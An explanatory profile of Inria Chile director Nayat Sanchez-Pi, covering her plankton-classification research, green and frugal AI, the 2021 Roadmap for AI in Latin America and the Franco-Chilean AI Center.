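# Nayat Sanchez-Pi on responsible AI for Latin America and global AI safety research

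## Who is Nayat Sanchez-Pi, and what has she researched?

Nayat Sanchez-Pi, also written Sánchez-Pi, is a Cuban-born computer scientist who directs Inria Chile, the Santiago centre of Inria, France's national research institute for digital science and technology. She works on applied artificial intelligence, and since 2020 she has led a project that uses AI to study ocean life. She also heads the Franco-Chilean Binational Center on AI, and in 2021 she published a "Roadmap" for AI in Latin America with five co-authors. SCAI's *Nayat Sanchez-Pi* (2025) lists her among the participants in the April 2025 Singapore conference that produced the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for AI safety research. Her views are of interest because she runs a European public institute's centre in Latin America, a region that mostly uses AI systems built elsewhere, and took part in a global discussion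 of how to make such systems safe.

Responsible AI and AI safety research overlap, but people in the two fields usually start from different concerns. Responsible AI means building and using AI so that it is fair, explainable, accountable and respectful of rights. People in this field often study systems already in use, asking, for instance, whether a bank's credit model rejects one group more often than another and who is responsible if it does. AI safety research is technical work on making AI systems trustworthy, reliable and secure, including against severe future risks such as a highly capable system pursuing a goal its developers never intended. Responsible AI draws more on law and social science, while safety researchers look mainly for engineering methods. Both groups want models whose workings people can inspect, and both worry about models that pass their tests but fail in conditions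 the tests did not cover.

Sanchez-Pi uses the language of responsible AI. At the launch of the Binational Center in February 2025, she spoke of "developing responsible and ethical AI for the common good", in remarks published by Inria Chile (2025). Her technical work is closer to the overlap between responsible AI and AI safety, since explaining a model's outputs and dealing with its failures under new conditions are common problems in classifying plankton.

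### From Havana to Santiago

Sanchez-Pi earned her first degree in computer science at the University of Havana. She then completed a master's degree in 2007 and a doctorate in 2011 at the Carlos III University of Madrid, according to *Nayat Sanchez-Pi*, an Inria Chile profile from the time of her appointment. Her doctorate won an Extraordinary Thesis Award. She taught at Carlos III while studying there, and made research visits to Lisbon and Dublin.

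Sanchez-Pi then worked in Brazil, first in a postdoctoral post at the Universidade Federal Fluminense and then, from 2012 to 2015, as scientific director of a Rio de Janeiro institute for logic and the philosophy of science. According to the current version of Inria Chile's *Nayat Sanchez-Pi*, she led projects there on AI, human-computer interaction and networked sensors for Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company. Neither profile lists a result of that work, so its importance is hard to judge. From 2015 she taught at the State University of Rio de Janeiro, where she founded and co-led a research group on AI and optimisation. In 2018 she joined a machine-learning team at Inria's Saclay centre, near Paris, and Inria's chief executive appointed her to lead the Chilean centre from 1 September that year.

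Inria is a public body whose researchers publish their results and which also tries to turn those results into companies, industrial partnerships and free software, probably best known for the machine-learning library scikit-learn. In March 2025, at Khipu, the main Latin American AI meeting, Sanchez-Pi said Inria's mandate was to "walk the extra mile and make those research results available to society", as recorded in Inria Chile's *The role of Inria and academia-industry collaboration in artificial intelligence* (2025). Inria Chile dates from 2012. According to a press release from the 2019 UN climate conference, carried by Mediabanco, it was Inria's only office outside France and had support from CORFO, Chile's economic development agency. Its projects then included online monitoring of the ponds where mines store their waste, a model to reduce mining accidents, and wind and wave models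 for offshore turbines.

### Multi-agent systems and ambient intelligence

Her earlier research dates from a time when "intelligent" software mostly meant many small programs working together. *U-Learning Within A Context-Aware Multiagent Environment* (2011) gives the standard definition of a multi-agent system as several interacting intelligent agents that can together solve problems that are difficult or impossible for one agent. The setting for this work is ambient intelligence. *Ambient Multimodality* (2007) explains that the field's long-term aim is to let people use a changing set of devices embedded in their surroundings without having to notice most of them. Such a system is "context-aware" when it takes account of the user's situation. For example, a museum guide on a visitor's phone could use one agent to track the visitor's position, another to hold a profile of the visitor's interests,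 and a third to choose which exhibit to describe.

Sanchez-Pi wrote *Reputation in user profiling for a context-aware multiagent system* with Virginia Fuentes, Javier Carbo and José Manuel Molina as part of this line of work. *A Survey on Context-Aware Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) still cites it. In this field, reputation is a score that agents build up about one another from past dealings. It matters when an agent must decide whose information to rely on, and the quality of a profile of a person's tastes depends on that information.

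Sanchez-Pi remained interested in sensors after she moved on from agents. In 2022 Hernan Lira, Luis Martí and Sanchez-Pi published a frost forecaster called GRAST-Frost, which appears in the publication list of Inria's *Artificial Intelligence and Modeling for Understanding Oceans and Climate Change*. They built a sensor platform at an experimental site and added data from ten nearby weather stations. Their model treats the data sources as points in a network and learns how much weight to give each place and each past moment when it predicts the minimum temperature 6, 12, 24 or 48 hours ahead. It outperformed standard statistical forecasting and neural networks that ignored the links between stations.

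### OcéanIA and the carbon pump

Sanchez-Pi leads OcéanIA, a four-year project that began in November 2020. Inria Chile's *OcéanIA* reports a budget of 1.5 million euros. The project brings together Inria Chile, three Inria teams in France, French marine laboratories, Nantes University, the University of Chile's Center for Mathematical Modeling and the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile. According to the Paris Peace Forum, Inria funds and carries out the work, while the Tara Ocean Foundation, which runs a research schooner, supplies data and strategic goals.

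In AIhub's *Interview with Nayat Sánchez-Pi* (2021), she said the project aimed to answer three questions: how the ocean mitigates climate change, how climate change affects its ability to do so, and which policies would protect that ability. Plankton, the mostly microscopic organisms that drift in the sea, are central to all three. Photosynthetic plankton take up carbon dioxide near the surface. Other organisms eat them, bacteria break down the remains, and part of the carbon sinks into deep water, where it stays out of the atmosphere for a long time. Oceanographers call this process the biological carbon pump. Its strength depends on which organisms live where, so predicting it requires something like a census of plankton.

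The crew of the schooner Tara sampled the length of the Chilean coast between February and April 2021. At each station they collected water at three depths and filtered it into up to five size classes, from viruses to crustaceans. Laboratories then sequenced the DNA and photographed the organisms under microscopes.

Labelled images were scarce. In *Artificial Intelligence, Machine Learning and Modeling for Understanding the Oceans*, Sanchez-Pi, Marti and colleagues (2020) described the field as one of "small data", poorly suited to neural networks that need very large training sets. They proposed few-shot learning, in which a network first learns general visual features from a large collection and then learns a new class from a handful of labelled pictures. They also proposed using anomaly detection to find new species by flagging organisms that fit no known class, and explainable models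 to show which parts of the organism led to the flag. Plankton cameras also photograph bubbles, sand and fragments of dead animals, so without an explanation a specialist has no quick way to tell a new species from debris.

The 2020 paper is a proposal and has no results. The later work is uneven. For anomaly detection, the most relevant item in the project's publication list is a 2021 publication on a detector called GCOOD, which Martí wrote with Brazilian colleagues and without Sanchez-Pi. They tested the detector on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of things like cars and cats, so the results support the method but give little evidence of how it would perform on plankton.

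The team presented two posters on explainability at Khipu in 2025. One used explainable models to relate the genetic material in seawater samples to environmental conditions. The other interpreted genomic predictions by combining language models with symbolic regression, a technique that searches for a readable formula instead of training a network. Inria Chile gives no accuracy figures for either. Sanchez-Pi has made a larger claim than the published figures yet support. In Inria Chile's *AI Action Summit* (2025), she said "we are unraveling the link between plankton genetics and climate regulation". An international committee had by then chosen OcéanIA as one of 50 projects, from more than 770 applications, to present at the Paris summit.

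A separate strand concerns physics. A physics-informed neural network learns from measurements and from a known equation at the same time. Its training minimises a sum of the form

L = a · L_data + b · L_physics,

where L_data is the error against the measurements and L_physics the amount by which the network's output violates the equation. Nobody knows in advance how to set the weights a and b. In 2022 Taco de Wolff, Hugo Carrillo, Martí and Sanchez-Pi treated the two errors as separate goals and searched for good weights together with the number of layers, the number of neurons and the activation function. They got accurate solutions to the Burgers equation and the wave equation. These are textbook tests, a long way from the circulation of a real ocean.

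### What the plankton models can do

The fullest results came in June 2026. *Planktonzilla* (Contreras, Valenzuela, Martí and Sanchez-Pi, 2026) merged 15 public image collections from 13 kinds of instrument into one set of 17.4 million pictures. Only 3.74 million of them show plankton. The rest show debris and camera artefacts, which the team kept so that others can train detectors to reject them. The source collections spelled and ranked the same organisms differently, so the team matched every plankton label to the World Register of Marine Species and kept it at the finest rank the evidence supported. Only about 30% of the plankton pictures are labelled down to genus, and about 6% down to species. Pooling the collections eased the small-data problem of 2020, but the problem remains at species level.

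The measure of success is macro-F1, which has a maximum of 1. For each class, precision P is the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct, recall R is the share of the class's images that the model correctly identifies, and F1 = 2PR/(P + R). Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of F1 over all classes, so a rare species counts as much as a common one.

An ordinary supervised classifier, which learns to label pictures, scored 0.874 at species level on classes included in its training. The team also trained image-text models, which learn to match a picture with a written description, here the organism's lineage from kingdom down to species. The best of those scored 0.825. With enough labels, "regular" machine learning worked best, at least for naming known plankton, although Sanchez-Pi had said in the 2021 interview that it does not work for the ocean problem.

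Testing on unseen classes is harder and closer to the project's original aims. The team used 113,089 images from 220 classes absent from the training data and compared their models with BioCLIP and BioCLIP 2, image-text models that other researchers had trained on pictures from across the tree of life. An image-text model can try to identify an unfamiliar class from its name alone (zero-shot) or from a few labelled examples. The table gives species-level scores for the two BioCLIP models before and after further training on the plankton images.

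| Model | Zero-shot | One example per class | Five examples per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioCLIP, before | 0.010 | 0.102 | 0.180 |
| BioCLIP, after | 0.023 | 0.101 | 0.172 |
| BioCLIP 2, before | 0.015 | 0.117 | 0.202 |
| BioCLIP 2, after | 0.070 | 0.142 | 0.226 |

Contreras and colleagues call the improvements moderate but consistent, which is true of BioCLIP 2 but not of the smaller BioCLIP. Further training slightly lowered the smaller model's score when it had examples to work from. A network of the same size that started from OpenAI's general image-text model did better, at 0.213 with five examples. A score near 0.2 is still too low for a system to name unfamiliar species without a specialist checking its answers.

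It also remains unclear how well the models cope with a new instrument. The paper starts from the problem that classifiers fail when the camera or the region changes, yet the 0.874 comes from test images drawn from the same collections as the training images. An appendix reports scores on 821,211 images from four collections that the team had held back, which would help test this, but every score matches the corresponding unseen-class score to the third decimal. Two different test sets would hardly produce identical scores, so one set of figures is probably a copying error.

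The team warn against relying on the models to estimate the make-up of plankton communities in regions, or with instruments, that the data cover poorly. They also note that precise sampling coordinates could help unauthorised fishing, so they released only location data that the original collections had already made public.

### The energy cost of AI

Training such models uses electricity, and Sanchez-Pi took up the conflict with climate goals early. At the 2019 climate conference, she convened a panel on "green AI" that discussed how computing can help cut emissions but also causes them. The speakers recommended transfer learning, which reuses a trained model instead of training a new one from scratch. They also repeated an estimate that computers would use 30 to 50% of energy resources by 2030, but the release Mediabanco carried gives no source for it.

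Two years later, Sánchez-Pi and Martí (2021) gave an invited tutorial, *Towards a Green AI*, at a conference on evolutionary computation, their own specialism. They looked to evolutionary algorithms for "an ecologically-viable artificial intelligence". These algorithms keep a population of candidate designs, discard the weak ones and vary the rest. They suit this problem because they can treat accuracy and resource use as separate goals and return a range of compromises, whereas ordinary training optimises a single score.

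Training all the models in the plankton paper took about 55 hours on 64 Nvidia H100 processors, or some 3,500 processor-hours, at a computing centre that the team says runs without fossil fuels. The supervised classifier took 2 to 3.5 hours per run and was more accurate on known classes than the image-text models, which took 10 to 15 hours per run.

### A digital twin of the ocean

OcéanIA's original term ended in October 2024, but the work has continued. On 13 October 2026 Inria Chile announced US$2.5 million from Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, to speed up work on a digital twin of the ocean, a computer model detailed enough to stand in for the ocean in experiments and forecasts. *Meet the Google.org Impact Challenge* describes the plan as an open "foundation model", one large model that others can adapt to many tasks, built from physical, biogeochemical and biodiversity data that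 are now stored separately. The US$36 million programme funds 17 projects, and Inria Chile's is the only one from a Latin American institution. Recipients also get six months of free technical help from Google staff and credits for Google's cloud computers.

So far the twin is a plan. The plankton work gives some idea of how much work building it will take. Reconciling 15 collections of a single kind of data, plankton images, required expert relabelling and about three weeks of continuous processing. The twin has to combine records like those with measurements of temperature, chemistry and currents that other teams took at other depths, places and times.

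## What does she say Latin America needs from AI?

*A Roadmap for AI in Latin America* (2021), which Sanchez-Pi wrote with five co-authors, is her fullest answer to this question. It argues that AI could help the region escape underdevelopment or could widen its inequalities, and that researchers should start work on the better outcome without waiting for governments. Her co-authors were Luis Martí, also of Inria Chile; Ana Cristina Bicharra Garcia and Marley Vellasco, who worked at two universities in Rio de Janeiro; Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who held posts in the United States, Spain and Chile; and Carlos Coello Coello of Mexico's CINVESTAV research centre. They wrote the paper for a side event that Sanchez-Pi chaired at the November 2021 Paris summit of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental body that promotes responsible AI. Inria Chile calls her the lead author, but the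 six do not say who wrote which part, so the claims belong to all of them.

She made the same claim in her own name in an interview with the summit's newspaper, which Inria Chile quotes. She said AI "can solve the problem of underdevelopment in the region", but without wide access to digital technology, "it can also exacerbate inequalities". On a T13 Radio podcast in January 2022, she said the region's development was unequal. The region had important applications and "a lot of talent", she said, "but we are far from exploiting our possibilities". According to Inria Chile, she also pointed to poor infrastructure and a lack of private investment and core government funding.

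### Why researchers should act first

The Roadmap argued for acting "bottom-up" because it found no sign that the region's governments would give AI more money or support, and it predicted that the pandemic would make matters worse. It therefore focused on what computer scientists could do under existing conditions in the short to medium term.

They also had to show that research was the right thing to do. They disagreed both with people in 2021 who thought AI methods were already good enough and only needed packaging for industry, and with those who predicted a new "AI winter", a period when progress stalls and funders lose interest. Existing methods depended on large labelled datasets and expensive computers, which much of Latin America lacked, so researchers who made AI work without them would help the region and advance the field.

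The plan is less bottom-up than it sounds. Researchers can develop new methods by themselves, but the Roadmap also calls for open data, shared infrastructure, regulation and better-targeted funding, all of which need governments. It acknowledges that some of its recommendations require "the convergence of different forces". The Roadmap also gives much less space to inequality than to growth. It calls inequality perhaps the hardest challenge, predicts that wealth will concentrate among the owners of machines and mentions a universal basic income, but its proposed actions barely address who would share in the gains.

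### Seven strategies, one budget

The evidence for low expectations of governments comes from a review of seven national AI strategies. The table gives the number of actions in each strategy and the review's main finding.

| Country | Document reviewed | Actions | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Unofficial plan, December 2019 | 76 | No funding policy or detailed action plan |
| Brazil | Strategy, 2021 | 73 | No financing or detailed action plan |
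| Chile | Draft, December 2020 | About 70 | No account of how public input changed the text |
| Colombia | Policy, November 2019 | 63 | A budget of US$31.6 million, but AI mixed with wider digital policy |
| Mexico | Citizens' agenda, September 2020 | 62 | No budget or governance plan |
| Peru | Consultation draft, May 2021 | 75 | No financing or governance plan |
| Uruguay | Consultation draft, January 2020 | 18 | Almost entirely about the government's own use of AI |

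Only Colombia attached a budget, and it also named responsible agencies and scheduled regular reviews. Argentina's plan ran to 242 pages, but the government changed before anyone published it officially.

A government may fund AI even if its national strategy includes no budget. Brazil's strategy contained no financing, but the authors thought "massive" government investment might explain why the country had 42% of the region's AI companies. They then reported that the Brazilian government had just announced a 90% cut in research investment. The better-supported complaint is therefore that public money is unreliable. Inria Chile's slides from the side event, *AI in Latin America*, make this point about Mexico, where most initiatives last no longer than one presidential term.

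The criticism of Chile is weaker. The authors complained that many people had helped prepare the policy but that the draft did not show what difference they had made. This complaint can only concern participation before the draft, because the month-long public consultation, which drew more than 200 replies, came afterwards. The text was also out of date when it was published. It treats the final policy as unpublished, but the Roadmap's own summary table and the event slides list a final version from October 2021.

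### Six obstacles

Sanchez-Pi and her co-authors identify six obstacles that widen the gap between Latin America and the leading countries in AI: public distrust, too few practitioners, misuse, poor data, expensive hardware and software, and fear of the risks of innovation.

In May 2021 a judge fined the São Paulo metro company for using cameras near advertisements to count the people who looked at them and record their reactions. The authors considered this a real harm and were glad that Brazil's data protection law could restrain it. They worried more about what they called the "Brave New Big Brother", a system that openly benefits many people while covertly steering them. They thought legal and social resistance to such uses of AI might cause the next AI winter, so AI's growth would depend on trustworthy systems.

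However, the authors thought a Brazilian AI bill went too far by requiring a "human in the loop", meaning a person who makes or approves the final decision, even where nobody is available to decide or the task can do no harm. They wrote as if the bill were already law, but according to the event slides it had passed only a first round of approval.

The authors complained that most real projects have a few good examples and a lot of noisy or unlabelled data. They added that large pre-trained models were generally not usable directly in local settings. Even when the code was free, universities, small companies and public bodies could not afford the hardware to run it. Companies also hesitated because an AI project costs a lot at the start and may not work. According to the slides, large Mexican companies often preferred to buy their systems abroad, which leaves local developers with fewer chances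 to prove themselves.

### The expert bottleneck

The shortage of practitioners matters most to the argument. In 2021, the authors wrote, most applications of AI amounted to a kind of consultancy, in which scarce and expensive specialists worked side by side with people who knew the hospital, farm or mine. If E is the number of specialist-years available each year and h the specialist-years that one application takes, the number of applications is at most

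N = E / h.

Suppose a country has 1,000 specialists and each application takes two specialist-years. It can build 500 applications a year. Training 10% more specialists raises that to 550, whereas tools that cut the work to half a specialist-year per application raise it to 2,000. The authors thought a large expansion of training was necessary but unlikely under existing conditions, so they proposed using AI to automate parts of the specialists' work and reduce the time each application takes.

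The inference is sound, but it doesn't support the "exponential escalation" they wrote of. Cutting h to a quarter produces a one-time fourfold increase in applications. The limit disappears only if h approaches zero, and much of a specialist's work is hard to automate. If specialists spend half their time working out with a hospital what it needs to predict and whether its records are reliable, automating everything else only doubles the number of applications. Data and money also limit that number.

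To spread the results, the authors proposed a shared platform that would carry lessons from one project to the next. Commercial users with little knowledge of AI could apply it to their problems and would pay a share of the revenue it brought them. The authors do not say who would own the platform. They say only that "the center engineers" would build it and do not identify the centre, which suggests that the passage came from an earlier funding proposal.

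### "Better and safer AI"

The research agenda follows from the bottleneck and starts with AutoML, software that chooses and tunes a learning method automatically. Because local data are scarce, the agenda also includes transfer, few-shot and active learning. Sanchez-Pi's team had already proposed the first two for plankton. In active learning, the program picks the examples that would be most useful for a person to label.

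Automation leaves fewer specialists to check the results, so other people have to check them. The authors want causal and explainable models that a doctor or farmer could read and judge. Sanchez-Pi told the 2023 Khipu meeting that her ocean project had a similar aim, according to Mediabanco. The agenda also includes formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system has some property for every input in a given range.

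The Roadmap calls underspecification a "cornerstone and severe problem". A training process is underspecified when it can produce several models that do equally well in testing but behave differently in use. The Roadmap relies on 2020 work by D'Amour and colleagues, who found examples in computer vision, medical imaging and language processing.

A frost forecast shows how this happens. Suppose a team has records from one inland valley and wants to predict how far the temperature will fall overnight. The model has two inputs: c is 1 if the sky is clear and 0 if not, and d is 1 if the air is dry and 0 if not. It predicts

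fall in °C = a·c + b·d,

and training chooses a and b. In this valley clear nights are always dry and cloudy nights always damp. The temperature falls by 6 °C on clear nights and stays level on cloudy ones. Any a and b that add up to 6 therefore fit the records perfectly. One training run might end with a = 6 and b = 0, another with a = 0 and b = 6, and another with both at 3, depending only on the random values they started from. All of these models also pass a test on nights that the team held back, because those nights come from the same valley.

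Now a grower uses the forecast on the coast, where a clear night can be damp. If the evening temperature is 5 °C, the models predict minimums of −1 °C, 5 °C and 2 °C respectively. Only the first predicts frost, and the grower can't tell from the test scores which model is right.

This is a serious difficulty for the plan to automate experts' work. AutoML picks the models with the best scores, and here the scores are equal. Explanation would help, because a meteorologist who saw the formulas might notice that one ignores humidity. Some records from the coast would also help. Formal verification would help less. It could prove that no model ever predicts a fall of more than 6 °C, but that is true of all the models, including the wrong ones. The Roadmap describes underspecification well and mentions it among the problems automated methods must tackle, but it offers no method of its own.

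### Her later emphasis on openness and frugal AI

At a United Nations open science conference in Tokyo in October 2025, Sanchez-Pi still spoke of a widening gap caused by scarce computing power and too few skilled practitioners. "AI must not be a luxury for major capitals", she said, in remarks published in Inria Chile's *Bridging the AI Capacity Gap through Open Science and Open Source* (2025). But she talked less than before about automating specialists and more about open-source software and "frugal AI", which aims for useful results with less data, energy and computing power. Her example was Inria's scikit-learn, which runs on an ordinary personal computer. She also called for "binding global rules", which researchers cannot create on their own.

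A month later, in Brasília, she presented frugal models as a way to make access to AI fairer, because they could run where electricity and internet connections are poor. Her examples in Inria Chile's *AI in Climate Change Mitigation* (2025) included forecasting frost and detecting deforestation. Frugal methods suit jobs like these, where a small model can do one task well. It is less clear that they could produce the most capable general-purpose models, whose developers have relied on enormous amounts of computing power.

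Training has also become more prominent. Inria Chile (2026) reports that its programmes have trained more than 350 students since 2018, and Sanchez-Pi calls training through research "the driving force" of a socially useful digital transformation. The same page says Chile is short of 6,000 digital specialists a year but gives no source. If that is roughly right, the programmes matter for the students and their universities but barely reduce the national shortage, as the Roadmap would lead us to expect.

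### How well the argument has aged

The Roadmap reads like a draft, and its authors called it a "live document" and acknowledged that it was incomplete. One sentence reports that the number of official Brazilian AI research groups grew "from X to Y", and the section on better and safer AI opens with an unfinished sentence. The Roadmap gives no source for its claim that less than 0.5% of the region's private investment went to AI, or for the growth in AI companies from about 260 in 2018 to 490 in 2020. It also says that 58% of companies invested in AI in 2020, against a regional average of 73%, without explaining which companies the 58% refers to. These faults don't affect the reasoning about experts, but they make the statistics unsafe to reuse.

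The Latin American AI Index, from the UN's regional economic commission (ECLAC) and Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence, now provides better figures. Its October 2026 edition covered 20 countries. Chile came first with 71.4 points, ahead of Brazil with 68.4 and Uruguay with 67, according to TeleSemana's *ILIA 2026* (2026). Yet Nogales (2026) reported in *Chile lidera por cuarta vez el Índice Latinoamericano de IA* that Chile has only 2.1% of the region's GPUs, the processors that train and run most AI models. A country can lead with so few because the score also covers research, adoption and governance. Brazil has 87.7% of the GPUs and 92% of the region's processing capacity, but Germany's capacity is 29 times larger than Brazil's.

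Hardware has therefore remained an obstacle, at least to building large models. Running them may be easier. At the launch of the index, the telecommunications economist Raúl Katz said the region had enough infrastructure for its expected use of AI models until around 2030.

Funding has hardly improved. About 85% of the countries have a national AI strategy in force or in preparation, but only Brazil and Colombia have set aside a budget, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Latin America and the Caribbean urged to take ownership of artificial intelligence* (2026). The Roadmap found one budget among seven countries, and the index finds two among 20. This strongly supports the authors' low expectations of governments, though their alternative has not closed the funding gap either.

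Data remain a problem partly for legal reasons. TeleSemana reported that most countries lack specific rules on text and data mining, which makes it harder and more expensive to train models locally. The developers of Latam-GPT, a regional language model, had to negotiate agreements for their data, which limited the model's scale.

It is harder to say whether general-purpose models have eased the shortage of experts. They do much of what the authors hoped AutoML would do. A small company can now ask a model in ordinary Spanish or Portuguese to sort complaints, summarise contracts or write a program, without first needing a specialist to train one. The claim that pre-trained models are generally not usable in the region no longer holds, at least for everyday work with text, where h has fallen a long way. It has probably fallen less for specialised scientific work. The plankton models, for example,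 still need an expert to check unfamiliar species.

Adoption has not followed at the same speed. The index estimates that 27.6% of large companies use AI, against 12.8% of medium-sized and 6.8% of small ones, and specialised skills remain scarce even though all 20 countries offer graduate programmes. These figures do not prove that a lack of experts is still the bottleneck, since small companies may find paid tools too expensive, distrust them or see no use for them. Testing this would require comparing how many specialist hours similar projects took before and after general-purpose models arrived, which the index does not measure. The models have probably removed the bottleneck for many simple uses, but not where mistakes have serious consequences and someone has to check the system properly.

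### Is more AI what the region needs?

Paola Ricaurte, a researcher at Mexico's Tecnológico de Monterrey, would instead start by asking who gains when AI spreads. At a Vatican conference covered by González (2026), she described the current model of AI as "extractivism", the large-scale taking of resources to maximise someone else's profit. She applies the term to the whole life of an AI system, from mining minerals to collecting users' data. A few corporations control the chain, and they train models on narrow datasets that leave out many peoples and languages. People can lose jobs, credit or their liberty as a result.

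This criticism exposes a weakness in the Roadmap, which mostly treats the region's problem as too little AI. If Ricaurte is right, faster adoption could send more data and money abroad and deepen the inequality the Roadmap warns about. Several of its proposed uses, such as routing trucks in mines and planning fruit exports, also serve industries that extract or export raw materials. José Manuel Salazar-Xirinachs, who heads ECLAC, gave a milder version of Ricaurte's warning when he presented the index, saying that passive adoption could deepen the region's dependence and widen its inequalities.

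The authors could reply that they share much of Ricaurte's diagnosis, but that refusing the technology would not give Latin Americans control over it. They warned that technology companies already captured enough of people's preferences to pursue their own ends, and that imported systems carry the values of the societies that made them. They proposed developing local expertise and models that need little data or computing power, to make the region less dependent on foreign suppliers. Ricaurte also asks for education, infrastructure and investment in local innovation, and she thinks the region can develop a different kind of AI.

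That reply addresses technical dependence better than ownership. Large companies can use open data and open-source code too, and they often have far more computing power to exploit them. The event slides include the remark that power will lie with "who owns the data and the robots" and suggestions such as shares for workers and investment through pension funds, but the Roadmap does not develop these ideas. Frugal methods have not made Inria Chile independent of the large companies either, because its planned ocean model relies on money and cloud credits from Google.

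## What has she done in Chilean policy and in cooperation with Europe?

Sanchez-Pi's clearest contribution to Chilean policy is the Franco-Chilean Binational Center on AI, which grew out of closer relations between Inria and Chile's science ministry. Inria Chile's *The Minister of Science of Chile visits Inria in Paris* records the first visit to Inria by a Chilean government authority, more than ten years after the institute opened in Santiago. Sanchez-Pi was among the hosts.

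In November 2024 the ministry and Inria formalised an agreement to create the Center, at a ceremony led by Presidents Gabriel Boric of Chile and Emmanuel Macron of France. The agreement made Inria Chile the Center's operator, and Sanchez-Pi directs both. According to Inria Chile's *The Chilean Ministry of Science and Inria announce the creation* (2024), the Center would support the international side of both countries' AI policies, build partnerships between universities and companies, and help students and researchers move between the two countries. It would start with six projects: AI evaluation, generative AI, AI for science, frugal AI, innovation, and support for public policies on AI.

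Neither the announcement nor the one that followed the launch gives a budget, an omission the Roadmap had criticised in several national AI strategies.

The launch took place at the Chilean embassy in Paris on 10 February 2025, the first day of the AI Action Summit, an international meeting of governments, companies and researchers. According to Inria Chile's *Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), Sanchez-Pi said the Center would connect the two countries' AI communities and expand their talent, computing, software and data. The Roadmap had already identified problems with all four.

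That April she presented 15 specific objectives at a Franco-Chilean conference. Inria Chile's *Franco-Chilean Scientific and University Cooperation Days* (2025) summarises them as closer cooperation between the two countries and between their regions, a stronger research and innovation community, and more joint work between universities. It does not list all 15, so outsiders cannot use them to check the Center's progress. The five actions she announced for 2025 are easier to check.

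### What became of the five actions

Two of the actions were research projects. One would work with INESIA, France's national institute for AI evaluation and security, to develop ways to test the reliability, robustness, cybersecurity and transparency of AI systems. The other would collect text for generative AI in "low-resource" languages, those with little digital material to train on. The Center would also expand Inria Chile's internships, hold the first Franco-Chilean AI summit in Chile, and arrange for the two countries to share computers and open-source software.

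The internships are the easiest to measure. Inria Chile chose 11 Chilean students for research placements in France in October 2024, before the Center opened, according to its *Digital talents of tomorrow* (2024). It chose 13 a year later and nine in October 2026. The programme was supposed to grow, but the latest group is smaller than the 2024 one. The plan also included placements in Chile, and four students from French engineering schools worked in Santiago in 2026.

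The funding is also modest. Universidad de Chile's *Bases Generales de Postulación Pasantías INRIA en Francia*, the rules for placements in early 2027, offers up to ten travel grants of US$2,500. Inria pays each student roughly 1,500 to 2,000 euros for the three months. The university expects to pay its grants around May, after the placements end, and warns students that they must cover their own travel and living costs until then, which favours those whose families can lend them the money.

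The summit was supposed to bring nine French AI research clusters to Chile in 2025. Inria Chile's cooperation news from May 2025 to June 2026 includes a gathering at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, but no Franco-Chilean AI summit in Chile. The summit probably did not take place as planned.

Computing made more progress, though mainly through a Chilean programme. In June 2025 Boric announced two supercomputing centres for AI, with 14 billion pesos of public money, or about US$14 million at the November 2026 exchange rate. The centre at the University of Chile is meant mainly for training large models. The other, in a company's data centre in Viña del Mar, will mostly run trained models for businesses, universities and public bodies. InvestChile's *Chile boosts artificial intelligence with supercomputing program* puts the state's share at no more than 80% of a project's cost. Each centre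 gets 7 billion pesos, so its partners must contribute at least another 1.75 billion.

Inria Chile (2025) calls itself a "key ally" of both centres, but Chilean universities and research centres lead the Santiago project, and Inria Chile is one of its 65 supporting institutions. Sanchez-Pi called the investment "a crucial step for Chile's digital sovereignty". She described sharing supercomputers with France as something Inria Chile would do in the future.

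Inria Chile organised a public discussion on open-source software in 2025 and published a conversation on the subject with Roberto Di Cosmo, the director of Software Heritage, which archives source code. These activities fall far short of the shared infrastructure she announced.

The most visible result in evaluation is LLACA, a Franco-Chilean initiative announced in September 2026 to test and improve what large language models know about societies and cultures. Inria Chile also organised a regional "datathon" on the subject for 3 October. A related paper published in March, *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (Karmim, Pino and colleagues, 2026), describes a test dataset for Latin America built from Wikidata, a public database of linked facts. The work was motivated by the problem that language models serve some cultures better than others.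 Sanchez-Pi is not an author, but her Inria Chile colleagues Luis Martí and Hernan Lira are.

Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of questions about French institutions and customs but only 60% of equally difficult ones about Chile. A test that covers only France would miss the problem, and a school or ministry in Santiago might choose the model because of its 90% score. Cultural tests are therefore useful, but they are only a small part of the project she announced with INESIA. A model that knows a lot about Chile could still reveal private data or fail under attack.

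### Joint research teams

The Center also issues calls for Associate Teams, which are three-year partnerships between Inria researchers and groups abroad. Two more teams began in 2026. According to Inria Chile (2026), the programme has funded 39 Franco-Chilean projects since 2012, and ten are active. Ten were also active in May 2025, so the Center has so far maintained the older programme without enlarging it. Chile already had more of these teams than any other country, according to Inria Chile's *Franco-Chilean Binational Center on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

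One of the new teams, RAISGATE, studies Stackelberg games, in which a defender commits to a plan and an attacker then chooses the best response to it. The team wants to use these games to prevent wildfires and to protect models trained across many computers from people who feed in false data.

A small example shows why the order of moves matters. Suppose an inspector can check only one of two data sources each day. False data from source A would do 3 units of harm, and false data from source B would do 1. If the inspector always checks A, the attacker uses B and does 1 unit of harm. If instead the inspector checks A with probability p and B the rest of the time, the average harm is

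3(1 − p) from attacking A, or p from attacking B.

The attacker picks whichever is larger, so the inspector does best by setting p = 3/4, which makes them equal. The average harm is then 0.75, less than under the fixed plan, even if the attacker knows the odds. RAISGATE deals with harder versions, in which conditions change at random and there may be several attackers.

### What "public interest AI" means

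On 11 February 2025, the day after the launch, Inria Chile, Inria and the Chilean ministry held a session on "public interest AI" at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris. The organisers' description in ENS-PSL's *Franco-Chilean Center on AI* (2025) comes closest to defining the term. They wanted "open, diverse and locally relevant AI systems", sustainable computing, inclusive rules for data and ethical standards.

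The speakers emphasised different parts of this, according to Inria Chile's *International Cooperation for Public Interest AI* (2025). Thibaut Kleiner of the European Commission said Europe and Latin America agreed that technology should serve people, not manipulate or control them. Di Cosmo argued for open-source software whose origins people can trace. Bruno Sportisse, Inria's chief executive, wanted governments to base AI policy on science because the field changes quickly. Chile's science minister, Aisén Etcheverry, said the Center was for companies and start-ups as well as universities.

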